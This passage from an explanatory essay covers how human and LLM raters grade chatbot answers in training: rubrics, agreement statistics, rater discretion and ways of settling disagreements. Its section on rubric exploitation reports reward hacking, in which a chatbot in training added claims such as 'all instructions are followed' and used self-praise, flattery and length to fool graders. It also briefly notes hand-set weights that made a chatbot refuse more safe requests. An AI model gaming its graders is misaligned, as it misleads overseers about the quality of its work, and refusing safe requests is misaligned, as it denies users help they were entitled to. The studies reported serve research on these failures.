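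Human experts may still catch criteria that are too lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to behave safely, compared rubrics from several models with a human-revised version. The revised version was generally stricter.

Other methods have models write more of the criteria. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model compares pairs of answers during training and adds criteria that the original rubric lacked. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained writes the criteria for its own rewards.

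Writing rubrics has nevertheless become a large business for people. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes one project at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data. Several hundred contractors wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours. Managers didn't tell one contractor whose AI she was training or what the project was for.

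### How well graders match experts

LLM graders come fairly close to human experts on yes-or-no criteria, but the experts also disagree with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, measured agreement on English conversations. Physicians reached an F1 of 0.728 with each other, and LLM graders reached 0.667 to 0.674 with the same physicians.

Giving graders more options made them less accurate. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI-written research reports, graders scored 0.72 to 0.76 against human judgements on yes-or-no criteria. Allowing partial credit lowered the figure by about 20 percentage points. This is a good reason to ask, for example, whether an answer names a drug's side effects instead of how well it covers them.

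Training can also improve a grader. He et al. asked contractors to check answers against rubrics and explain each verdict, then trained a grader on the results. Its F1 against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.728.

Consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. In *Rubricon* (2026), the model GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict again on 97.2% of criteria, but a grader can also repeat its mistakes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five graders disagreed most. For news summaries, the graders then agreed more with one another but no more with human experts. On two other sets of material, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The rewriting may have led the graders to share a reading of an unclear phrase that differed from the experts' reading.

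*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a grader to match the median verdict of several leading models instead of human labels. If those models share a misreading, the grader will learn it too.

### How models exploit rubrics

A chatbot in training can learn to give answers that score well for bad reasons, which researchers call reward hacking. In experiments by He and colleagues, the chatbot began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader into passing them. The researchers solved the problem in their experiments by adding two criteria, one against such self-assessment and one requiring the answer to end with a complete sentence.

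Patches like these work only against tricks that someone has noticed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and excessive length as known ways to fool graders.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric. They trained chatbots on medical and scientific questions and had three leading models recheck the grader's verdicts. The share of newly earned credits on medical questions that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Graders often passed an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for something the answer only implied.

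Gaps in the rubric remained even with the strong grader. When the three models compared medical answers using the rubric, they picked the trained chatbot's answer over the original's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they picked the original's on 78.4%. The trained chatbot's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. No humans judged the answers in this comparison, so the models' biases may have affected the result.

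The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including expected content. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that checked for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. Physicians had the same difficulty, since about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench goes to content an answer should include.

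*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes how to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a chatbot can't rely on one template that satisfies them all. This doesn't make up for criteria that were never in the rubric.

### Where discretion remains

A rubric leaves three important decisions open: which criteria to include, how to combine them, and what their words mean.

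In the burglary example, removing the criterion on judgmental language would raise answer A to 2.5 and answer B to 2.6. The chatbot would then learn to prefer answer B, the lecture, although every remaining verdict was correct. OpenAI had a harder choice to make about suicide hotlines. Under its rules for gentle refusals, an answer ranks higher if it gives no specific resources, and the researchers marked down a sample answer that included a US hotline number. The rule spares users abroad a useless number, but a user in the United States might have needed it. Some raters had favoured including the number, but the researchers decided against it for every answer.

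Weights leave room for judgement even when the criteria are fixed. Gunjal and colleagues chose theirs by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights. OpenAI used a program to find weights that reproduced an order the researchers had already chosen. When they set the weights by hand, the chatbot generally refused more safe requests.

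Adding up points can also hide differences between answers. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that answers can meet quite different criteria and get the same reward. If a correct diagnosis is worth two points, and a disclaimer and a summary are worth one each, an answer with only the correct diagnosis would tie with one that gets the diagnosis wrong but includes the other two.

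He and colleagues avoided this by giving a reward only when an answer met every criterion. Their chatbot then scored 58.1 on their test, compared with 53.6 when they based the reward on the fraction of criteria met. The test itself also required every criterion, which favoured the stricter rule. That rule can be very hard to satisfy when the rubric is long. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) notes that small chances of failure add up quickly over 20 criteria. A model that meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 20 only 36% of the time.

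Some developers leave the weighting to the grader. Gunjal and colleagues found that showing a grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score worked better overall than their fixed weights. This gives the grader much the same freedom as a human rater whose guideline lists several qualities without ranking them.

The wording of a criterion also matters. OpenAI defined judgmental language as language that criticises the user's request or moral values, and gave "That request is reprehensible" as an example. Answer A in the burglary example is harder to classify. "I can't help you rob your neighbour" could be a plain description of the request, or the word "rob" could accuse someone who had only asked how to get in. If the grader put the probability of judgmental language at 0.9 instead of 0.1, A's total would fall from 2.35 to 1.15, just below the lecture's, reversing their ranking.

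### Why rule-following raters are easier to replace

If a rater is only extending the designers' judgement, in Coyne's sense, an LLM grader can do the same job, and the company can test it against an answer key, as OpenAI did with its 518 labelled answers. But if the company wants to know what a particular person prefers, using a machine's verdict instead changes what the rating means, and there is no answer key for a person's sincere preference.

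Graders are also cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), grading every answer in a small training run cost about $12. Han and Kim paid $237 for nearly 130,000 requests to their graders, less than a fifth of a cent each.

Some raters have already automated their own work. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs after using AI to do the work. One admitted needing "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the authenticity of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement" and removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

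Mercor's explanation makes sense when a rating is meant to show what an expert thinks, because an AI-written rating would be false evidence of that. The objection is weaker if the contractor was only applying rules that an LLM grader could apply equally well. Even then, the company would be paying a person for an LLM's ratings, with no record of which ratings came from an LLM. The ban suggests that the companies still want something from these contractors that they don't expect an LLM grader to provide, at least on loosely defined tasks such as judging whether an answer is "appropriately warm".

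OpenAI's projects also use contractors to review other contractors' work and catch those who rely on AI. These reviewers may not use AI themselves, or software that is supposed to detect it. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, unusual punctuation and very fast work, but they have no checklist that gives a definite answer. They are told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and not to share their reasons with the person they suspect, who could use them to hide AI use better next time.

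## How much judgement the rules leave

Researchers estimate raters' discretion in two main ways. They can check how often raters agree, because a guideline that settles most comparisons should lead different people to the same verdicts. They can also apply the rules to a set of comparisons without raters and count how many comparisons the rules settle.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement rates are hard to interpret, because they include the agreement that chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes it:

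κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers and agree on 80, when they would agree on 50 by chance. That is 30 agreements beyond chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's raters in 2022 gives a kappa of 0.45, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's raters and researchers gives 0.26.

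Chance agreement is higher when raters give one verdict most of the time. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use remembered preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0, because a rater who accepts every pair will agree with the other person 199 times whatever the materials contain. The result gives no evidence that the two would have agreed about a faulty pair.

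Raw agreement on rare faults also needs caution. In *MEDAL* (2025), raters checked chatbot conversations for specific problems. They agreed more than 95% of the time on unsafe or false content, but less often on repetitiveness (above 74%). The researchers attribute the difference to some problems being more objective than others. That is plausible, but two raters who each flagged 3% of conversations at random would still agree on about 94% of them.

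When raters just choose the answer they prefer, kappa can be very low. Three people compared chatbot replies for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, and agreed on 57.6% of choices on average. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.23 across pairs of raters. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) also deals with sensitive conversations, but its two lay raters had a rubric with score descriptions and worked examples, and took a comprehension check. They scored 191 pieces of AI advice on three scales. Their kappas, calculated with a version that gives partial credit for near misses, were between 0.79 and 0.89. The raters, materials and questions also differed between the projects, so the instructions may explain only part of the gap.

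### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

An experiment on hate speech by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) isolates the effect of instructions more clearly. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* distinguishes two ways of collecting ratings. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask raters for their own opinions in order to study how beliefs vary. In prescriptive annotation, they ask raters to set those opinions aside and apply one belief spelled out in the guideline. A social media company that wants to remove posts under its own policy needs prescriptive ratings.

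The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two raters.

| Group | What raters saw | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
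| Prescriptive | The same question as the control group, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters agreed 74% of the time, but the kappa implies that they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance. They agreed far more often when they had detailed guidelines.

The control group is the most informative for companies that write short instructions. Its raters had a definition and a question about criteria, yet they agreed with each other no more than people reporting their personal feelings did, and there was no systematic difference between the two groups in which posts their raters disagreed about. Naming a standard had little effect until the researchers also explained how to apply it. This supports the earlier suspicion that raters told only to prefer "helpful" and "harmless" answers will keep using their own judgement, although labelling a tweet is a simpler task than comparing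 two long answers.

Röttger and colleagues' distinction partly overlaps with Coyne's. Prescriptive rating suits raters who extend the designers' judgement, and descriptive rating suits those who provide evidence of what a community thinks. Low agreement in a prescriptive project means that raters have misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is inadequate. In a descriptive project it may accurately reflect a divided public, though raters' mistakes can look the same. Röttger and colleagues warn against collecting ratings without deliberately choosing either approach, because the resulting data neither represent people's opinions nor apply a consistent policy. Anthropic's 2022 data come close to this, because raters mostly used their own ideas of helpfulness and harm but the company pooled their choices into a single score.

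Few experiments have varied the instructions people get for rating chatbot answers. In a small test for *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two experienced raters judge 100 pairs of answers with rubrics written by experts and with rubrics written by Google's model Gemini. The raters chose the answer marked as better in the researchers' reference data 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics, but only 61% of the time with Gemini's. Guessing would give 50%. When Gemini did the grading, it chose the marked answer 83% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 54% with its own.

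The pairs came from a deliberately difficult collection, in which the worse answer was often longer, better formatted or more confident. Because the same people rated under both conditions, differences in ability can't explain the drop, though the raters may have remembered some pairs. The test shows that changing the rules can greatly change raters' verdicts. It doesn't show whether Gemini's rubrics were worse than none, because the researchers didn't ask the raters to work without one.

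More detailed instructions can bring one LLM grader closer to human judgement and move another further away. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, kept people's scores fixed and changed only the instructions for LLM graders. For word choice in one set of student essays, adding context and three examples raised the agreement between GPT-4o's ranking and the human ranking from 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 means the same order. The same changes lowered agreement for Meta's Llama 3.1 from 0.55 to 0.51.

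### Why raters can agree and be wrong

Raters can agree closely when they follow a bad rule. One request in *RubricBench* was for sexualised content about a real celebrity. The experts' rubric required a polite refusal, while the model-written one rewarded vivid physical detail. Two raters who faithfully followed the model-written rubric would both choose the explicit answer, and the bad rule would not lower their kappa.

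Raters can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. For *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two people read 200 sentences from news articles and mark which of 12 guidelines applied to each. The researchers then used those choices to label each sentence subjective or objective. The raters chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, but for 66 of these, their choices led to the same label.

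Another pair of raters labelled the sentences directly, as raters usually do. They reported relying more on their own criteria as the work went on and checking the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have absorbed the rules by then, but their labels couldn't show whether they had. Asking raters to record the guideline they used would give a company better evidence, but it took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for direct labelling.

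Asking the same person again doesn't solve the problem either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable in a repeat test, even if the company meant something else.

Checking whether ratings are correct requires a standard from outside the group of raters, such as the designers' own ratings. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* compared its lay raters' ratings with those of the study's designers and found kappas of 0.82 to 0.90. This is good evidence that the designers had conveyed their standard to the lay raters, but the standard itself could still be mistaken. If ratings are supposed to be evidence about a fact, such as a safe dose, someone also has to check the fact.

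Improving agreement may not move raters towards such a standard. Han and Kim found that clarifying disputed parts of a rubric made LLM graders agree more with each other but did not bring them closer to experts. For comparison, they also rewrote some randomly chosen parts. On news summaries, these random rewrites raised agreement among the graders much less than the targeted ones did but left them slightly closer to the experts, though the difference in closeness was small enough to be due to chance.

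### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Agreement figures don't reveal which comparisons the rules decide. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measure this by checking two answers against each principle separately. A principle supports whichever answer follows it better, or neither if it is irrelevant or both follow it equally well. There are three possible results:

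- **Consensus:** at least one principle supports an answer and none supports the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle supports each answer.
- **Indifference:** no principle supports either answer.

Suppose the principles are to be helpful, avoid harm, and avoid acting as if giving professional advice. A user with back pain asks about adding ibuprofen to paracetamol.

| Answers | Be helpful | Avoid harm | Avoid professional advice | Result |
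|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: normal doses with all the main warnings; B: double doses of both | A | A | Neither | Consensus for A |
| A: normal doses, but no warning about blood thinners; B: a suggestion to ask a pharmacist | A | B | B | Conflict |
| A: "Ask your pharmacist."; B: "Your pharmacist can tell you." | Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifference |

When the principles agree (consensus), they decide the rating. When they conflict, the rater has to choose which principle matters more. When no principle favours either response (indifference), the rater's choice may depend on taste, habit or a coin toss.

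Buyl and colleagues then measure how raters use this freedom. Their arbitrariness score is the share of consensus cases in which a rater chooses the answer that no principle supports. Suppose someone rates 100 pairs, of which 50 are in consensus, 20 in conflict and 30 indifferent. If this rater goes against the consensus in five of the 50 consensus pairs, the score is 10%, regardless of their choices in the other pairs.

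Principle supremacy is the share of conflicts between two principles in which the rater sides with a given one. If helpfulness and harm avoidance conflict in 20 cases and the rater chooses the less harmful answer in 15, harm avoidance has a supremacy of 75% over helpfulness. The researchers turn these percentages into a priority weight for each principle, using the same sigmoid function as the Bradley–Terry formula. In this example, a difference of 1.10 between the two weights would predict the 75%.

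### Raters and rules they had never seen

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public collections of ratings: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They used 21 statements as principles, taken from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project on training a chatbot with public input. GPT-4o decided which answer, if either, followed each principle better.

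| Measure | Anthropic's data | PKU's data |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Raters' general preference went against a consensus | 28.9% | 14.4% |

The researchers put the conflict rate at 15–20%, slightly higher than their chart shows for PKU. On both datasets, the principles left about half the comparisons or more undecided, mostly because no principle favored either response rather than because the principles conflicted.

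PKU also asked its raters narrower questions. They went against the consensus 20.0% of the time when judging which answer was more helpful, and 14.0% when judging which was safer.

Neither the company nor the university had given raters the 21 principles, which the researchers applied afterwards, so these figures don't show that raters disobeyed their instructions. "Arbitrary" here means departing from a rule that the rater had never seen. *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior*, a news summary from Harvard's engineering school, gives the misleading impression that raters "often override what the written rules would suggest".

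The raters' instructions may explain some of the results. Judging by their choices in Anthropic's data, raters gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and low priority to being helpful or obedient. Anthropic had asked these raters to identify the more harmful reply, so they were right to give helpfulness little weight. If a reply had only helpfulness in its favour, a rater who chose the other reply for being slightly less harmful would count as arbitrary.

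PKU's raters had more detailed instructions than Anthropic's, with 19 categories of harm and a rule that an answer safe in every category must rank as safer than one that wasn't. They also went against the consensus less often. This is consistent with detailed rules reducing discretion, but it is weak evidence because the two datasets contain different answers and different raters.

Some departures from the principles probably happened because raters were inconsistent. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed their minds often enough to suggest that a rater who went against the principles might not do so again, though the test had only ten participants and concerned a different kind of answer. The reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data went against the consensus about 22% of the time. The raters they learned from did so more often, probably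 because random errors partly cancelled out in the models. The 22% could reflect consistent preferences among raters or mistakes by the reward models.

GPT-4o's verdicts are another source of error. In one of Buyl and colleagues' examples, a user claims that some people will always be rich and others poor. GPT-4o found that five principles supported a reply about inequality of opportunity, and that the principle of avoiding professional advice supported the other reply, which only questioned the user's view. Neither reply gave professional advice, so the last verdict is doubtful, but it was enough to make the pair count as a conflict between principles.

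Even rare mistakes can add up across 21 principles. Suppose one principle correctly supports one of two answers, the other 20 are irrelevant, and GPT-4o has a 1% chance of wrongly finding that each of those 20 supports the other answer. If the mistakes are independent, about 18% of such pairs will look like conflicts. GPT-4o's real error rate is unknown here, and some errors would hide conflicts instead of creating them, but the measured conflict rates are low enough for such mistakes to affect them noticeably.

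When GPT-4o acted as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time on both datasets. Since GPT-4o had also judged the answers against each principle, this shows that it was consistent with itself. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o could favour its perspective over human values, and that even deciding whether an answer follows one principle can take discretion. They also note that their 21 principles aren't a complete framework and that they studied only two safety datasets.

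### Comparing people's priorities with models'

To compare priorities, Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by weight for each rater or model, then counted the pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite order. Twenty-one principles form 210 pairs, so a difference of 35% means about 74 pairs are reversed.

| Compared with human raters' general preferences | Anthropic's data | PKU's data |
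|---|---|---|
| Two reward models trained on the raters' choices | 14.3% and 20.5% | 15.9% and 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| PKU raters' judgements of helpfulness | – | 25.6% |
| PKU raters' judgements of safety | – | 32.1% |

The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well. The three chatbots, all from 2024, differed more from the raters on Anthropic's data, where the human ranking partly reflects a question about harm. The chatbots were asked only which answer was "better", so part of the gap may come from the difference in questions.

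PKU's ratings support this explanation. Asking people which answer was safer, instead of which they preferred overall, changed the apparent ranking of principles by 32.1%. That is more than the difference between people's overall preferences and those of any of the three chatbots on the same data. A guideline writer can therefore change what raters appear to value by changing the question.

Buyl and colleagues also used their reward models to train two smaller chatbots, but this brought the chatbots' priorities no closer to the raters' on either dataset. The researchers take this as a sign that human discretion may not carry over from the reward model to the chatbot. However, they measured these priorities by asking the chatbots to compare two answers, and training may have changed how the chatbots write answers without making them better at judging them.

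### Less silence, more conflict

A new principle can reduce discretion by supporting one of the answers in a case of indifference, which was the most common kind of open case. The case then becomes one of consensus. But a new principle can also turn consensus into conflict by supporting the answer that the other principles don't. It can't create indifference or remove an existing conflict, because the other principles still support the same answers.

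Suppose each principle supports neither answer in 80% of comparisons, A in 10% and B in 10%, independently of the others. With n principles, the chance of indifference, where no principle supports either answer, is 0.8ⁿ. The chance of consensus, where at least one principle supports an answer and none supports the other, is 2(0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ). In the remaining comparisons the principles conflict, with at least one supporting each answer.

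| Principles | Indifference | Consensus | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| 6 | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| 12 | 7% | 43% | 50% |
| 21 | 1% | 20% | 79% |

In this example, a list of six principles decides more comparisons than a list of any other length. Beyond six, the conflicts that extra principles create outnumber the gaps they fill. Real principles aren't independent, since a racist answer is often also cruel, and this helps explain why Buyl and colleagues found far fewer conflicts with 21 principles. Their list still contained some principles that seem bound to clash, such as one that a chatbot should put the common good above individual preferences or rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare.

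A guideline writer can reduce conflict between two opposed principles by removing one or narrowing both. Buyl and colleagues point out that this may leave more comparisons that no principle covers.

Ranking the principles avoids that trade-off. Buyl and colleagues did not rank theirs, so they count every disagreement between principles as a conflict, including ones that a ranking would settle. If avoiding harm always came first, raters would choose the pharmacist answer in the earlier example. But an absolute ranking would also make a tiny reduction in harm outweigh a large gain in usefulness. OpenAI's 2022 rule avoided this by making an exception for much more helpful answers, but the exception left raters some discretion.

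### What judges do when the law runs out

Legal philosophers have long disagreed about what a judge does when existing law doesn't settle a case. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules have clear applications and uncertain ones. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a toy car. Hart thought that in uncertain cases the judge has to choose, and in doing so makes a little new law.

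The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that judges still have legal principles to follow when the rules run out. A rule either applies or it doesn't, but a judge must weigh principles against each other. In Dworkin's best-known example, a New York case from 1889, a young man had murdered his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. The law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that people shouldn't profit from their own wrongs. Dworkin thought the judges had found the decision that the law as a whole required.

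The disagreement affects whether a rater can be wrong in an open case. On a view like Hart's, if the guideline doesn't settle the conflict over the answer without the blood-thinner warning and the suggestion to ask a pharmacist, the rater may choose either way, and the company has no basis for calling either choice a mistake. On a view like Dworkin's, the rater should work out which choice best fits the guideline's other rules and purposes, and could get this wrong. The second view suits raters who are extending the designers' judgement, because the designers may have a clear preference even if they forgot to write it down.

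Raters are in a worse position than judges to do what Dworkin asks. Judges can normally draw on earlier decisions, and they explain their rulings, which higher courts can correct. A rater may have only a guideline, and often records a choice without giving reasons. Buyl and colleagues add that legal precedents develop slowly, whereas a deployed model can repeat a rater's judgement across millions of conversations.

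Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, to argue in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that longer lists of rules can't eliminate this kind of judgement. Before applying a principle, someone has to decide which facts of the case matter, how broadly to read the principle, and how much weight to give it against other principles. A further rule could guide those decisions, but someone would have to interpret that rule too.

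Razeghi concludes from Buyl and colleagues' results that raters "hold the real decision-making power". The evidence doesn't establish this, because those raters weren't applying the principles. The general argument that rules need interpretation also doesn't establish how much judgement remains. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines raised agreement between raters from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.78, so raters reached the same verdict on most posts even though the guidelines needed interpretation. Röttger and colleagues accept that every guideline has gaps in which raters must use their own judgement, but those gaps can be large or small.

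Razeghi also identifies a limit to measuring discretion with fixed pairs of answers. A chatbot can answer an unclear request, refuse it, or ask a question, but a rater can choose only between the answers on offer. For the user with back pain, the best reply might be to ask whether they take blood thinners. If neither answer does this, a rule in favour of asking would support neither, and a count of decided cases would not show that the rule mattered.

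## How disagreements between raters are settled

Even with detailed instructions, raters sometimes disagree about the same pair of answers, and a company that wants one verdict needs a way to choose, called adjudication. Two or more raters judge a case separately, software or a manager flags it if they differ, and someone decides which verdict stands. The company may then add that decision to the guideline as an example. If only one person rates each comparison, the company never finds out whether another rater would have disagreed.

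Many projects combine several methods. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of whether AI tutors teach safely, two raters labelled each item in the first two stages and discussed any disagreement. If they still disagreed, a senior researcher decided. In the third stage, three raters labelled each item and the majority label was used. The senior researcher settled only the 4.2% of cases in which all three gave different labels.

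### Who decides

Suppose three raters compare the two answers to the user with back pain. Two prefer the advice on combining the drugs, and the third prefers the suggestion to ask a pharmacist, because the advice omits the warning about blood thinners.

| Method | Who decides | What happens to the minority view |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The two raters who agree | It drops out of the final label, along with the reason for it |
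| Discussion until consensus | The group, or its most persuasive member | The others hear it and may adopt it |
| Senior reviewer | One person, usually chosen by the company or its contractor | It wins if the reviewer shares it |
| Escalation to the AI company | The people responsible for the guideline | It may lead them to change the rule for everyone |

Majority vote is easy to apply, and Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, describe it as current practice in data labelling. They had 170 people label hate speech and found that the labels were related to rater characteristics such as age and personality. A majority vote can therefore remove the view of a particular group as well as an individual's mistake.

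Three raters can also give three different labels, which leaves no majority. When this happened in *PsyGUARD* (2024), a system that detects suicide risk in counselling, the raters had to discuss the case. The researchers also calculated kappa for each of 27 batches and sent back any batch below 0.6 until the raters had revised it enough to pass. This catches careless work, but it also gives raters a reason to agree with each other so they can finish the batch. Because every final kappa had to be at least 0.6, the scores are weak evidence of how clear the rules were.

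Having a senior reviewer settle a disagreement is quicker than having raters discuss it, and probably more consistent across cases. This suits a company that wants raters to extend its designers' judgement, since it can choose a reviewer who knows what the designers want. With escalation, raters take hard cases straight to the designers or their colleagues, as OpenAI's raters did with researchers in a chat room. The company can then see where its guideline is unclear. Raters don't decide the outcome, but they influence which questions the company considers.

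### How often the third person matters

Suppose the guideline determines the answer to a comparison, and each of three raters independently gives that answer with probability 0.8. All three give it 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two give it 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority gives it 89.6% of the time.

Now suppose two raters judge each case and a reviewer settles any disagreement. The raters disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. If the reviewer always applies the guideline correctly, the final verdict is right 96% of the time. In the other 4%, both raters make the same mistake, so the reviewer never sees the case. If the reviewer is only as reliable as the raters, the final verdict is right 89.6% of the time, the same as with a majority of three, but the company pays for an average of 2.32 judgements per case instead of three.

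| Chance that each rater gives the guideline's answer | Majority of three gives it | Two raters split |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 32% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 48% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 48% |

The last row shows that when most raters misread a rule, the majority is wrong more often than a single rater. The French mathematician Condorcet described both effects in 1785. The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If one confusing sentence misleads all of them in the same way, extra votes don't help.

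In open cases, the guideline doesn't determine the answer. If raters are evenly divided on these cases, the third rater has to break a tie in 50% of them instead of 32%. A dishonest third rater therefore decides the outcome more often in open cases, where nobody can use the guideline to show that the vote was wrong.

A dishonest reviewer has the same chance of deciding a case as a dishonest third voter but is harder to catch. A third voter who always opposes the guideline's answer is outvoted by two colleagues in 64% of decided cases, so their record soon looks suspicious. The reviewer sees only cases where the raters disagreed, so at least one rater will have chosen the answer the reviewer picks.

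### What discussion changes

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports the most detailed experiment on discussion between paid raters. The researchers recruited 316 people on Mechanical Turk for two tasks. One was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic, and the other was to use a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. They put people into groups of three with one dissenter, although some groups shrank to two opposing members when someone dropped out.

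Group members exchanged written comments under pseudonyms in two rounds. Each then privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". The researchers took two precautions against strategic behaviour:

- They hid the revised labels until everyone had submitted one, to reduce the opportunity for strategic voting.
- They gave extra tasks to people with few disagreements to discuss. Otherwise, raters could have saved themselves work by guessing the popular answer at the start.

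Of 136 groups that began split two to one, about half settled on the original majority view. The rest either adopted the dissenter's view or failed to agree. A majority vote would have overruled the dissenter every time. The researchers conclude that their procedure discouraged people from just following the group, but they had also promised a bonus if everyone chose the correct answer, which gave members a reason to take a good argument seriously.

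Groups were less likely to reach agreement when members thought the case was subjective, the definition was fuzzy or the evidence was contradictory. Some people in the task about places said rereading the definition settled the matter, while some in the sarcasm task complained that they had no instructions on what counted as sarcastic. Even so, after accounting for these and other factors, the researchers found no clear difference between the tasks in how often groups agreed.

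Discussion also made people more accurate on the sentences about places, for which the researchers had correct answers. Asking people to reconsider didn't detectably help, whether or not they could see that others disagreed, but these two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 members, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Oddly, groups in which everyone wrote a similar amount were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. Perhaps in the more successful groups, the member who had spotted the answer did most of the explaining.

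Longer exchanges can improve accuracy more. In *Cicero* (2018), people argued over several turns about a word-association puzzle based on the game Codenames, and their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. In the published version, *Cicero* (2019), discussion improved accuracy on the task about places by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems that allowed less back-and-forth. Both tasks have right answers, which limits how far a persuasive person can mislead the others. Open cases, which have no single right answer, lack this limit, so a rater with a political aim may gain more by arguing well than by casting one false vote.

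Raters can also discuss their labels with a chatbot. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025), 133 people labelled items from the 2018 experiment and then discussed their reasoning with a language model. The researchers told the model to ask questions and not to use outside knowledge. People changed 15.0% of their labels, compared with 9.3% in the 2018 experiment. The increase came entirely from the task about places, where they changed 23.9%, up from 7.6%, and their final labels were more accurate than those in 2018.

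Most of the changes in that task were from "expressed" to "not expressed". People made this change to 18.5% of all labels, compared with 4.4% after human discussion. The known answers suggest this was mostly an improvement. But if a chatbot pushed raters in one direction on a political question, a company would have no answer key to check whether the chatbot had helped them reason or biased them.

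### Experts, written rules and pressure

Experts with detailed rules still leave many disagreements unresolved. Schaekermann et al. (2019) asked 36 sleep technologists, in panels of three, to classify 10,349 half-minute stretches of sleep recordings into five stages. At least one panel member disagreed in 44% of cases. The experts then took turns reviewing the disputed cases, with the others' arguments on screen. To submit a verdict, they had to cite at least one of 36 written rules and state how far the recording met that rule's conditions. After three rounds, 37% of the disagreements remained.

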